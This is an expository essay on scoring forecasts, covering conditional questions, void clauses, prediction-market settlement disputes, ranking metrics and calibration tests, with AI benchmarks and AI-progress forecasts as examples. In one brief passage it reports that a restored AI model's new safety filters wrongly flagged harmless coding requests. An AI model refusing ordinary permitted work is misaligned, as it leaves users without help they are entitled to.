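Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y was z or less and 0 otherwise. The squared term is therefore the Brier score for the threshold z, and w(z) is that threshold's weight.

The last column of the table above uses another remedy, the censored likelihood score. If the outcome is in the top 5%, forecasters get their usual log score. Otherwise, their score depends only on the probability they gave to the outcome falling below that level. This penalizes the extremist for every false alarm and restores the correct ranking.

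Weighted rules let an evaluator decide which errors matter most, but they can't make up for having too few disasters to score. In simulations where one of two competing forecasts was exactly right, Lerch and colleagues found that the ordinary log score identified the correct forecast about as well as the weighted scores did, and much better than weighted scores that counted only very extreme outcomes. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain why. The most powerful test between two such forecasts compares the probabilities they gave to everything that happened, which is what the difference in their log scores measures.

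### A condition fixed in advance

A conditional question counts only if a stated condition B holds, and is void otherwise. Let r be P(A|B), the probability the forecaster gives to event A if B holds. Counting void questions as zero, the expected Brier score from reporting q is the one for an ordinary question with probability r, multiplied by the chance that B holds:

P(B) × [(q − r)² + r(1 − r)].

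P(B) and r(1 − r) do not depend on the report, so the best report is r. The score is therefore strictly proper for P(A|B), as long as B has some chance of holding. The same argument works for any proper score, because the brackets contain the expected score in the cases where B holds.

The proof holds only if the evaluator fixes B before anyone forecasts and forecasters have no influence over B. An evaluator who excuses misses is also, in a sense, asking a conditional question, because p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − e)) is the probability of a yes given that the question counts. But whether it counts depends on the evaluator's leniency, so forecasters have to predict that leniency as well as the event.

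If an earthquake would void the port question, the right answer is 96% instead of 91.2%. The forecaster who forgot about earthquakes then has an excess score of zero, while anyone who reported 91.2% has an excess score of 0.0023. But a shipping company deciding whether to rely on the port still needs the 91.2% figure.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asks AI models about share prices several years ahead and tells them to treat every probability as conditional on the company's shares still being listed. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide what return a delisted share earned. However, the answers describe only companies that survive, so an investor would also need the chance that the company fails.

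The condition's wording can change the right answer in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a new terminal has a 50% chance of opening this year, and there is a 20% chance of a strike that would not affect the opening. Each event is equally likely to fall on any date. If a strike at any time in the year voids the question, the right answer is 50%. If a strike voids the question only when it comes before the opening, a year in which the terminal opens and a strike follows still counts as a yes, but a strike in a year with no opening always voids the question. The chance of a yes is then 45% and the chance of a no is 40%, so the right answer is 0.45/0.85, or about 53%.

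### Four ways to write the question

**A void clause** limits the question to years without an earthquake. If earthquakes are rare, it voids few questions, but it can void many at once, since one earthquake affects every port on the same fault. The clause also gives a lot of power to whoever decides whether the condition held. If a small tremor closes one dock for a week and the port narrowly misses last year's total, a forecaster who reported 96% gets a penalty of 0.92 if the question counts and none if it is voided. The clause should name a data source and a threshold, such as a magnitude, and the person who applies it should not see the forecasts.

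With **paired questions**, the forecaster gives the chance of a yes if there is no earthquake and the chance if there is one. The right answers for the port are 96% and 0%. One question of each pair always counts, so every port produces a score, and a ruling about the tremor only changes which question is scored. But the two answers still don't show how likely the forecaster thought an earthquake was.

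Some AI forecasters already make paired forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a commercial forecasting tool, describes forecasting an outcome both with and without a condition, in a single run so that the two answers are consistent. If the answers are nearly the same, users can conclude that the condition hardly matters.

**A separate question about the shock** supplies the missing probability. The law of total probability then combines the three answers:

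P(yes) = P(no earthquake) × P(yes | no earthquake) + P(earthquake) × P(yes | earthquake)

= 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.912.

The log score also lets the evaluator see which judgement went wrong, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If an earthquake strikes, the right forecaster scores ln(0.05) = −3.00 on the earthquake question and ln(1) = 0 on the port question. In an ordinary bad year, the two scores are −0.05 and −3.22. A forecaster who put the earthquake at 0.1% would score −6.91 on the earthquake question if it struck, but this would not affect their score for understanding trade. Someone still has to decide whether a doubtful tremor counts as an earthquake, and that decision now settles the earthquake question, which is itself scored, as well as determining which of the other two questions counts.

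**A tree of conditional questions** adds further events, such as a strike, with a separate forecast for every combination. Each event needs a rule that defines it and a ruling on whether it happened. The number of combinations doubles with each event, so ten events give 1,024. Alexander remarks that it would be crazy to ask people for so many forecasts, but an AI could produce them for a slightly higher bill. Only one combination happens at each port, so most of the forecasts will never be scored. Forecasters can shrink the tree by leaving out events that would no longer change the answer, such as a strike after an earthquake has closed the docks.

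The table gives the expected numbers for 1,000 ports on unrelated faults, with an independent 10% chance of a strike at each port.

| Design | Questions asked | Questions void | Scores in the rarest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void clause | 1,000 | 50 | none for earthquakes |
| Paired questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50 with an earthquake |
| Pair and earthquake question | 3,000 | 1,000 | 50 with an earthquake |
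| Full tree with earthquake and strike | 7,000 | 4,000 | 5 with both |

The third design seems best for most evaluations, because it keeps every port and separates knowledge of the shock from knowledge of everything else. A void clause is enough when the evaluator doesn't care whether forecasters predicted the shock.

Asking for several related probabilities also lets an evaluator check whether they are consistent before any question resolves. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) does this with the probabilities of one event, of a second event given the first, and of both. Suppose an AI gives a 95% chance of no earthquake, a 96% chance of a yes if there is none, and an 88% chance of both. The last figure should be 91.2%, the product of the first two. Forecasts of 94.15%, 95.28% and 89.71% would have a total log score about 0.003 better whatever happened. A system that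 always answered 50%, 50% and 25% would also pass this check, so passing it doesn't show that forecasts are accurate.

### A clause that decided a market

In January 2026, the prediction market Kalshi listed the question "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?". Under its rules, if Iran's leader left office solely because he died, Kalshi would settle the market "based upon the last traded price (prior to the death)". Solflare's *Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?*, a copy of the listing, shows that this clause was already in the rules when the market priced his leaving before March at 6% and before September at 37%.

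US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February. According to Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026), traders had put more than $54 million into the Kalshi market, and those who had bet on his departure expected to be paid.

The clause clearly covered death but left the timing unclear. O'Boyle (2026) reports in *Kalshi's Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem For Its Wall Street* that Kalshi first announced it would use the last price before "confirmed" reports of the death. Rumours were already circulating, and the chance of Khamenei's removal stood at 68% on Kalshi, so traders could still influence the settlement price. Kalshi then announced that it would use the last price before the death itself. It finally used the price from before the strikes began, which was just under 2% for the nearest deadline. It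 also refunded fees and later purchases, at a cost of $2.2 million.

Other markets treated the same death differently. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that PredictIt had asked whether Khamenei would vacate his office by 1 May, and settled the question as yes. Gemini had asked whether he would remain in office, and settled that as no. Polymarket's rules, given in Struct's *khamenei out as supreme leader of iran by february 28*, covered any way he might lose his position. Yet Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that the platform still had not paid out on 3 March, because traders disagreed about when he died. Kalshi's own wording also varies between contracts, and under the terms of another one, death does not count as leaving office.

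Such differences greatly affect forecast scores. Suppose a leader has a 5% chance of resigning or being ousted this year, a 10% chance of dying in office and an 85% chance of staying.

| If the leader dies, the question | Right forecast | Its Brier score after a death |
|---|---|---|
| Settles as yes | 15% | 0.7225 |
| Settles as no | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Is void | 5.6% | none |

Kalshi's rule is close to a void clause. If traders understand the rule and the price stays steady until the death, a fair price c must satisfy c = 0.05 + 0.10c, which also gives 5.6%. The equation doesn't hold if the price moves as the death approaches or if traders haven't read the rule. O'Boyle suspects that even the price before the strikes largely reflected the chance that Khamenei would be killed.

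On 2 March, Kalshi added a general version of the clause to its rulebook and gave itself the power to halt trading when someone may be dying. If the last price seems unfair, a Kalshi committee decides the value. An evaluator would do better to give that decision to someone with nothing at stake. Kalshi would have earned about $500,000 in fees from the market if it had not refunded them.

Clauses like this may become more common in the United States. According to the law firm Cahill, a proposed federal rule would require contracts on a leader being "out of office" to exclude unlawful removal from the events that pay. This matters for AI benchmarks that take their questions from prediction markets, as Prophet Arena does from Kalshi. A model that sees only the title of such a question may forecast well whether the leader will be out of office, but be scored under rules that exclude unlawful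 removal.

### A conditional probability is not an effect

People often want conditional forecasts to help them decide what to do, but P(A|B) is the chance of A in cases where B happens. It does not show what would happen if somebody made B happen.

Suppose a port's owners may buy new cranes, and the cranes would have no effect on this year's freight. Trade is equally likely to boom or slump. The port has a 90% chance of beating last year in a boom and 50% in a slump. The owners can see which is coming, and they buy cranes in 80% of booms but only 20% of slumps. The right conditional forecasts are

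P(yes | cranes) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%,

P(yes | no cranes) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%.

The cranes appear to add 24 points, although they do nothing. In Alexander's political example, a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and then continues, so a forecast of the economy given a Democratic win will be gloomy even if their policies are harmless. Choosing between actions by comparing conditional market prices has the same weakness.

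For an earthquake, the two quantities are nearly the same, because trade doesn't cause earthquakes. The difference between 96% and 0% is the earthquake's effect. For a strike, the two quantities can differ, because workers may be more likely to strike when the port is busy. The years without a strike would then include more slumps, and a forecast conditional on no strike should allow for that.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that an AI could approximate a causal forecast by adding more conditions. In the crane example, it would estimate a 90% chance in a boom and a 50% chance in a slump, with or without cranes. This works only if the conditions include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and nobody can be sure of that for a real election. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but knows of no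 study of how well it works. FutureSearch has a separate tool for questions about conditions that the user controls.

An evaluator can't score the causal answer in the same way as the conditional one, because if the owners buy the cranes, nobody will see how the port would have done without them. But if a coin toss decided which of 200 ports got cranes, an evaluator could estimate the cranes' average effect by comparing the two groups. Evaluators can rarely arrange that for elections or wars, which is one reason *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds.

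### How AI systems handle conditional questions

The most direct evidence on real-world conditional questions comes from a Forecasting Research Institute test of AI systems, which Alexander reported in November 2026, about a year after it took place. According to Alexander, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea of a condition. Alexander gives no scores or model names, so it is hard to tell how large the gap was or how much of it remains. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement. They thought current systems were still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

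Tests of reasoning suggest that newer systems may have overcome part of the problem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave language models new evidence and compared their revised probabilities with those from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence. In one test, a model had to identify an invented type of protein from a series of measurements. Models generally broke the rule when they answered without working through the question, but those that could reason at length and run code came very close to the correct answers, even where no exact formula existed. However, the protein test supplied the starting probabilities and the rules linking measurements to proteins. A forecaster asked how an election result would affect a stock market has to estimate both the starting probabilities and how the two events are linked. In simulated worlds, Lee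 and colleagues found that models usually revise in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

An evaluator could also ask a system for both a plain forecast and a conditional one, then compare their scores on the questions where the condition held. The conditional forecast uses more information, so it should score better. If it scores worse over a long record, the system is handling conditions badly. If the right forecast is 50% without the condition and 60% with it, this test needs about 400 scored questions, as in MacKay's example of a ten-point error. The evaluator has to ask about 800 if each condition has an even chance of holding. The institute is working on a new benchmark for conditional questions and expected results within a few months of Alexander's report.

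## How should a predicted ranking be scored when a shock reorders it?

Some forecasts rank things, such as ten AI models on a leaderboard. A shock that moves one item also changes the places of others. If the predicted leader drops to last place, every other model moves up by one, so a forecaster who ordered the other nine perfectly has all ten in the wrong place.

How well an evaluator can account for a shock that reorders a ranking depends on what the forecaster was required to report. A bare ordering lists the items from first to last. A probability distribution over orderings gives the chance of every possible order, so it shows how confident the forecaster was.

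### Distances between orderings

Evaluators usually score a bare ordering by its distance from the actual one. Kendall's distance, D, is the number of pairs that the forecast put the wrong way round. For n items, Kendall's tau rescales it to run from 1 for a perfect forecast to −1 for a complete reversal:

τ = 1 − 4D / (n(n − 1)).

Spearman's distance, S, adds up the squared differences between each item's predicted and actual places. The matching correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)).

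In the example of ten models, the leader's fall reverses 9 of the 45 pairs, so tau is 0.6. Spearman's distance is 90, made up of 9² for the leader and 1 for each of the other nine models, which gives a correlation of 0.45. Spearman's correlation is lower than tau here because it squares the leader's fall.

The two distances can also reward different forecasts. The expected Kendall distance is the sum, over all pairs, of the chance that the pair finishes the other way round. The best ordering therefore puts one item above another whenever it is more likely than not to finish higher. (These preferences can run in a circle, with A likely to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A. The best ordering is then the one with the lowest total chance of error.) With rᵢ for an item's predicted place and Rᵢ for its actual one, the expected Spearman distance is

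Σ (rᵢ − E[Rᵢ])² + Σ Var(Rᵢ).

The forecaster controls only the first sum, which is smallest when the items are in order of their expected places.

Suppose three models will finish in the order A, B, C unless a regulator withdraws A, in which case the order will be B, C, A. The chance of a withdrawal is 45%. A is still more likely than not to beat each rival, so A, B, C has the lowest expected Kendall distance. But the expected places are 1.9 for A, 1.55 for B and 2.55 for C, so B, A, C has the lowest expected Spearman distance, even though that order cannot happen. Because the best forecast depends on the distance used, the evaluator should announce the distance before anyone forecasts.

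Neither distance accounts for how confident a forecaster is. Someone who gives the order A, B, C a 30% chance and someone who gives it a 99% chance may both submit it, and they get the same score whatever happens. In *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) similarly criticise measures based on the rank of the right answer for not adequately penalising overconfident mistakes.

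### Scoring a distribution over orderings

Three items have six possible orders, but ten have 3,628,800, so forecasters need a compact way to state the probabilities. The Plackett-Luce model gives each item a weight, and an item's chance of finishing first is its share of the total weight. The model then removes the winner and fills second place the same way from the remaining items, repeating this until every place is filled.

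With weights of 5, 3 and 2 for A, B and C, the order A, B, C has probability

5/10 × 3/5 × 2/2 = 0.3.

The other orders have probabilities of 0.2 (A, C, B), 0.214 (B, A, C), 0.086 (B, C, A), 0.125 (C, A, B) and 0.075 (C, B, A).

**The log score** takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual order. It is strictly proper for the whole distribution, so forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe each possible order has.

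**The pairwise Brier score** treats every pair as a yes-or-no question:

Σ (qᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ)²,

where qᵢⱼ is the forecast probability that i finishes above j, and Xᵢⱼ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, proves that a sum of strictly proper scores elicits each separate probability, even when the outcomes depend on one another. This score therefore elicits the chance for each pair, but no more than that. A forecaster who thinks all six orders equally likely reports 50% for every pair. So does one who is sure that the order will be either A, B, C or its exact reverse, with equal chances.

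The pairwise score is closely related to Kendall's distance. Hilfiker and colleagues describe a general way to turn a suitable distance into a proper score. The evaluator takes the average distance between the actual outcome and outcomes drawn from the forecast, then subtracts half the average distance between two such draws. The subtraction gives forecasters credit for admitting uncertainty. With Kendall's distance and the weights above, the score for the outcome A, B, C is 1.061 − 0.678 = 0.382 (after rounding), which equals the pairwise Brier score.

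**The ranked probability score** judges the forecast for one item's place:

Σ (Fₖ − 1{place ≤ k})²,

where Fₖ is the forecast probability that the item finishes in place k or higher. It elicits the item's chance of finishing in each place, and it penalises near misses less than large ones.

The table compares the forecaster who used weights of 5, 3 and 2 with one who gave 99% to the order A, B, C and 0.2% to each of the other five orders. Higher is better for the log score, and lower is better for the other scores.

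| | Weights 5, 3, 2: result A, B, C | 99% sure: result A, B, C | Weights 5, 3, 2: result B, C, A | 99% sure: result B, C, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's distance | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Spearman's distance | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Log score | −1.20 | −0.01 | −2.46 | −6.21 |
| Pairwise Brier score | 0.38 | 0.0001 | 1.06 | 1.98 |
| Ranked probability score for A | 0.28 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 1.98 |

The three proper scores reward the confident forecaster when the expected order occurs and penalise them heavily when a shock sends A to last place. If the weights are right, the unsure forecaster's log score averages −1.68 and the confident one's −4.35.

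### The M6 competition

A large public financial contest tested the ranked probability score for a year, beginning in March 2022. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, in which teams forecast the relative returns of 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds over each of twelve four-week periods. For each asset, a team gave the probability that its return would rank in each fifth, from the worst 20 assets to the best 20.

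M6 divided the ranked probability score by five. On that scale, a team that was certain an asset would finish in the top fifth scored 0.2 if it finished one fifth lower and 0.8 if it finished in the bottom fifth. A naive forecast of 20% for every fifth scored 0.24 on assets that finished in the top or bottom fifth, 0.12 on those in the second or fourth, and 0.08 on those in the middle. Since each fifth always contains 20 assets, the naive forecast averages 0.16 in every period, apart from small effects of ties, even when a market shock changes which assets do well.

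Of the 163 teams that competed for the full year, only 38 beat the benchmark overall. The other 125 would have done at least as well by treating the assets as indistinguishable. Three teams beat the benchmark in all twelve periods. If every period had been a coin toss, we would expect only 0.04 such teams, so these three probably had some skill. But each team's 1,200 scores provide less evidence than their number might suggest, because one shock to an industry can move many assets at once.

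### Lists of the most likely outcomes

Forecasters often care about only a few of the possible outcomes. Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, shows how to score a list of the k most likely outcomes and their probabilities. If there are m outcomes and the listed ones have a total probability of T, the evaluator gives each unlisted outcome an equal share of the rest, (1 − T)/(m − k). The padded log score is ln u, where u is the probability that the completed forecast gives to what happened. The padded Brier score is

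1 + Σ t² + (1 − T)²/(m − k) − 2u,

where t stands for each listed probability. (This version adds up the errors on all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

Under either score, a forecaster who lists k outcomes does best in expectation by naming the k most likely ones with their true probabilities. Each listed probability must be at least as high as the share given to each unlisted outcome, since otherwise the list has left out something more likely. An evaluator can also compare lists of different lengths, because adding the next most likely outcome with its correct probability never worsens the expected score.

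In one of Resin's examples, five outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 44%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Naming the favourite as certain has an expected Brier score of 1. Stating its 50% probability instead improves the score to 0.6875, and adding the second outcome's probability improves it to 0.5867. The complete distribution scores 0.5862, so adding the last three probabilities barely improves the score.

The choice between the two scores matters more when a shock produces an unlisted outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to one ordering of ten models and lists no others. If the leader is then withdrawn, the padded log score is −17.4, because the remaining 10% is spread over more than 3.6 million orderings. The padded Brier score is 1.81, close to its maximum of 2. If the forecaster had also given 10% to "the leader finishes last and the others keep their order", the log score would have been −2.3.

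The question of which company will lead a leaderboard also suits this method. LiveBench is a set of tests for AI models whose questions change regularly so that models cannot memorise the answers. Kalshi offers contracts on which of nine companies will lead its coding table on 31 December 2026. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), in August traders gave Anthropic close to 60%, while a panel of eight experts gave OpenAI 36.7% and Anthropic 35.0%. Counting "any other company" as a tenth outcome, the padded Brier scores would be:

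| Leader on 31 December | Market (Anthropic 60%) | Panel (OpenAI 36.7%, Anthropic 35.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| Another company | 1.29 | 1.20 |

The panel put the chance of the tenth outcome, a win by an unlisted company, at 9.5%. Such a win would make all nine contracts worthless. In August, the fifth-placed model belonged to Abacus.AI, which had no contract.

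### The area under the ROC curve

Researchers also use rankings to judge forecasts on a set of yes-or-no questions. They order the questions from most to least likely, then measure the area under the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms as the cut-off for predicting yes is lowered. If every question that resolved yes is paired with every question that resolved no, this area is the share of pairs in which the forecaster ranked the yes higher. A random order averages 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Because the area depends only on the order, it doesn't measure calibration.

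Byrne shows that this score is proper for rankings if the outcomes are independent. It is also proper if the number of yes outcomes is fixed in advance, as when exactly three of ten models will finish in the top three. In that case, a shock can change which models succeed but not how many.

A common shock can break the guarantee when the number of yeses varies. In Byrne's example, one of two equally likely hidden states underlies 100 questions, ten of which share a feature.

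| | Chance of yes for the 10 questions | Chance of yes for the other 90 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 40% | 50% |
| State 2 | 95% | 90% |
| Overall | 67.5% | 70% |

An honest forecaster ranks the 90 questions above the ten, for an expected area of 0.496. The reverse order scores 0.504, so dishonesty pays.

The problem comes from dividing by the number of yes-no pairs in each state. In the first state, about half the answers are yes, which gives roughly 2,500 pairs, and the honest order gets about 90 more of them right than wrong. In the second state, nearly all the answers are yes, which gives only about 860 pairs, and the honest order gets about 45 more of them wrong than right. Across both states, the honest order gets more pairs right than wrong. But the average area weights the two states equally, so each mistake counts for more in the state with fewer pairs.

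Byrne proves that the total number of correctly ordered pairs, without the division, is a proper score for rankings even when outcomes are related. An evaluator who expects common shocks should therefore use the total, or ask for probabilities and use the Brier score.

Neither version works if forecasters can add questions to their ranking one at a time after seeing earlier answers. A forecaster could place each new question below all the past yeses and above all the past noes. The ranking would then stay perfect whatever the answers were, even if the forecaster knew nothing about the questions. Benchmarks that run continuously need to collect the ranking for each batch before any of its questions settle.

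### When one item drops out

Suppose a regulator withdraws A after forecasters have submitted weights of 5, 3 and 2 for A, B and C. The evaluator can still score the Plackett-Luce probability that B finishes above C, which is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. If B finishes above C, the Brier score is 0.16 and the log score is −0.51. If C finishes above B, the scores are 0.36 and −0.92.

An evaluator who doesn't want a withdrawal to affect the score can announce beforehand that every pair containing a withdrawn item will be void, much as a void clause drops a question. In the earlier table, the pairwise Brier score after B, C, A was 1.06. Voiding the two pairs that contain A removes 0.90 of that and leaves 0.16, from the forecast for B over C.

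An evaluator who wants forecasters to allow for withdrawals can instead place withdrawn items last. Forecasters can then combine two sets of probabilities. Someone who thinks A has a 5% chance of being withdrawn would give B, C, A a probability of

0.95 × 0.086 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.111.

If the withdrawal happens and B finishes above C, that forecaster's log score is −2.19, compared with −2.46 for someone who used the weights alone.

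Both calculations use the 0.6, which assumes that removing A leaves the relative odds of B and C unchanged. Plackett-Luce makes this assumption, but it is not always true in practice.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it therefore had to disable both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. According to a later notice that Willison also reproduces, the Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

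Forecasters have little basis for estimating the chance of another withdrawal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …*, wrote in October that the government still had not published its framework for controlling AI models.

The episode affected forecasts about Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two models' answers. Arena calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which is Plackett-Luce for two items (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded Fable 5 at the top of the text leaderboard on 11 June with 1510 points, ahead of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking), with 1504. On the usual Elo scale, a six-point lead means winning only 50.9% of direct comparisons.

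Suppose a forecaster on 11 June gave Fable 5 an 80% chance of leading at the end of the month, Opus 4.6 a 4% chance, Google's best model 10% and OpenAI's 6%. These numbers are hypothetical. If Fable 5 disappears, Plackett-Luce shares out its 80% in proportion to the other chances:

| | Before | Plackett-Luce after removal | If Opus 4.6 takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 80% | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 4% | 20% | 84% |
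| Google | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 30% | 6% |

The last column is much more plausible. Opus 4.6 had a small chance of leading mainly because Fable 5 was just above it. Google and OpenAI probably each needed a new model to take first place, and lowering the score to beat from 1510 to 1504 would hardly have made that easier. When Fable 5 is removed, the odds between Google and OpenAI stay at 10:6 in both calculations, but the odds between Opus 4.6 and Google change from 4:10 to 84:10. The assumption can therefore hold for one pair and fail badly for another.

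Market prices are consistent with this. CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026) reports Polymarket's odds on which company would have the top-ranked Arena model on 30 June. On 15 June, three days after the withdrawal, traders gave Anthropic 89.9%, Google 6.5% and OpenAI 2.8%. Applying Plackett-Luce to the hypothetical forecast would have cut Anthropic's chance from 84% to 20%.

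However, the price is not a clean test, because traders may have expected Fable 5 to keep its place while nobody could use it. Arena was still adding the model to another leaderboard on 15 June. The market's rules referred to the highest-ranked model in the table and did not mention customer access. A question about the best *available* model could have had a different answer, which would also have depended on the measure used. The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* named OpenAI's GPT 5.5 as the best model left, although Opus 4.6 was next on Arena's text leaderboard.

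A forecaster should not simply give a restored model its old weight, because the model may not return at the same strength. 商傳媒 reported that the restored version of Fable 5 had new safety filters that wrongly flagged some harmless coding requests. On 12 July, Arena recalculated the model's scores on four leaderboards, using only votes since 1 July.

Forecasters can avoid the worst of these errors by predicting the leading company first and then the leading model within each company. The evaluator can also ask for the chance that Opus 4.6 finishes above Google's best model, with and without Fable 5 on the leaderboard. If the two answers differ, the forecaster does not accept the Plackett-Luce assumption for that pair, and the evaluator should score the answer given for the case that occurred, not one calculated from the original weights.

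## How can an unforeseeable event be told from one the forecaster should have expected?

Forecasters who missed an event like the withdrawal of Fable 5 can always say that nobody could have known. An evaluator can test this claim by comparing their whole record with what chance would produce if their forecasts were right, checking whether their misses tend to fall in the same direction, and working out what they would have predicted had they known about the shock. These tests can show that the excuse is false, but they can't prove that an event was unforeseeable.

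### Is the record worse than chance would make it?

A forecaster's own probabilities imply how bad their score should be. In 1986 the statistician David Spiegelhalter turned this idea into a test, which we can derive from MacKay's split of the Brier score. If the forecasts are right, q equals p, the excess score disappears, and the split becomes

(X − q)² = q(1 − q) + (X − q)(1 − 2q).

The first term is the score the forecaster should expect, and the second is luck. Spiegelhalter's z-statistic adds up the luck over all the questions and divides it by its standard deviation:

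z = Σ (X − q)(1 − 2q) / √(Σ (1 − 2q)² q(1 − q)).

Over a long record of independent questions, right forecasts give a z above 1.64 only about 5% of the time.

The forecaster described earlier gave 80% to ten questions and 20% to ten others, before a shock turned three of the expected yeses into noes. The luck adds up to 1.8 and its standard deviation is 1.07, so z is 1.68 and the forecaster narrowly fails the test.

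However, the 5% figure is only approximate for twenty questions. Every miss worsens this forecaster's score by the same amount, so we can count the misses instead. There were seven, when we would expect four. The exact chance of seven or more is 8.7%, which is weaker evidence against the forecaster. When the forecasts vary too much for such a count, an evaluator can run a simulation. They draw a random outcome for each question using the forecaster's own probability, score the results, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of simulated scores that are worse than the real one shows how unusual the record is.

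Metaculus ran such a simulation after critics described its users' forecasts about AI as "near chance". On 64 yes-or-no questions, the users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, while always reporting 50% would have scored 0.25. In the simulation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same probabilities scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score therefore gives no reason to think the forecasts were badly calibrated.

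It doesn't show that they were well calibrated either, as Metaculus acknowledged, because 64 questions are too few to detect moderate errors. If a forecaster reported 75% on 64 questions that each had a true probability of 65%, Spiegelhalter's test would miss the overconfidence about 40% of the time.

The test misses some errors however long the record is. A forecast of 50% adds nothing to z, because 1 − 2q is zero. Errors can also cancel. Suppose a forecaster is always ten points too high, reporting 80% when the true probability is 70% and 20% when it is 10%. The 80% forecasts score worse than expected and the 20% forecasts score better, so z averages zero.

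The test can also fail a perfect forecaster if one shock decides many questions. In the example of 100 ports on ten faults, the right forecast of 91.2% implies 8.8 noes. Two or more earthquakes strike about 9% of the time, and two would produce about 23 noes. That is a z-score of 5, which independent questions would produce about once in 3.5 million records. An evaluator can avoid this by simulating the earthquakes first and then the ports. But the evaluator has to ask how the forecaster thought the ports were connected, because separate forecasts for each port don't show it.

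### Do the misses point the same way?

Bad luck should push outcomes above a forecast about as often as below it. If most outcomes fall on one side, the forecaster may have a systematic bias. For yes-or-no questions, an evaluator can compare the number of yeses with the sum of the forecast probabilities. A forecaster whose probabilities are always ten points too high would expect 100 yeses from 100 forecasts of 80% and 100 of 20%, but would typically see only 80, which is 3.5 standard deviations too few. Spiegelhalter's calibration test would usually miss this bias.

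In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of AI progress forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
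| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
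| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two were higher than most people's. In two of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell outside the predicted interval, both times because Todd had predicted much slower change than occurred.

If each forecast had been equally likely to be too slow or too fast, and the errors had been independent, the chance of all six being too slow would have been 1 in 64. But the errors are clearly related, because faster AI research raises test scores, revenue and use at work together. Suppose half of the variance in each error came from one shared cause and half from causes specific to that forecast. The chance of all six being too slow would then be 1 in 7, and the chance of all six erring in the same direction would be 2 in 7. The effective sample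 size would be below two.

Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and some other forecasts held up. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

The shared cause is a weaker excuse if forecasters keep making the same mistake. Surprisingly fast AI progress in 2025 might excuse every forecast made in 2024, but forecasters in 2026 already knew about it. Alexander says that the best people and AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts disagree that there is a problem. But counting years instead of questions gives few observations. If forecasts were equally likely to be too slow or too fast, three in a row would be too slow by chance one time in eight.

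The reasons for the errors are more informative than their number, and Todd gives two. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Todd's forecasts often assumed something halfway between the old and new trends, which seems a reasonable response to that uncertainty. But Todd also overlooked that, on the relevant scale, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. That mistake was avoidable at the time. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected for both, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

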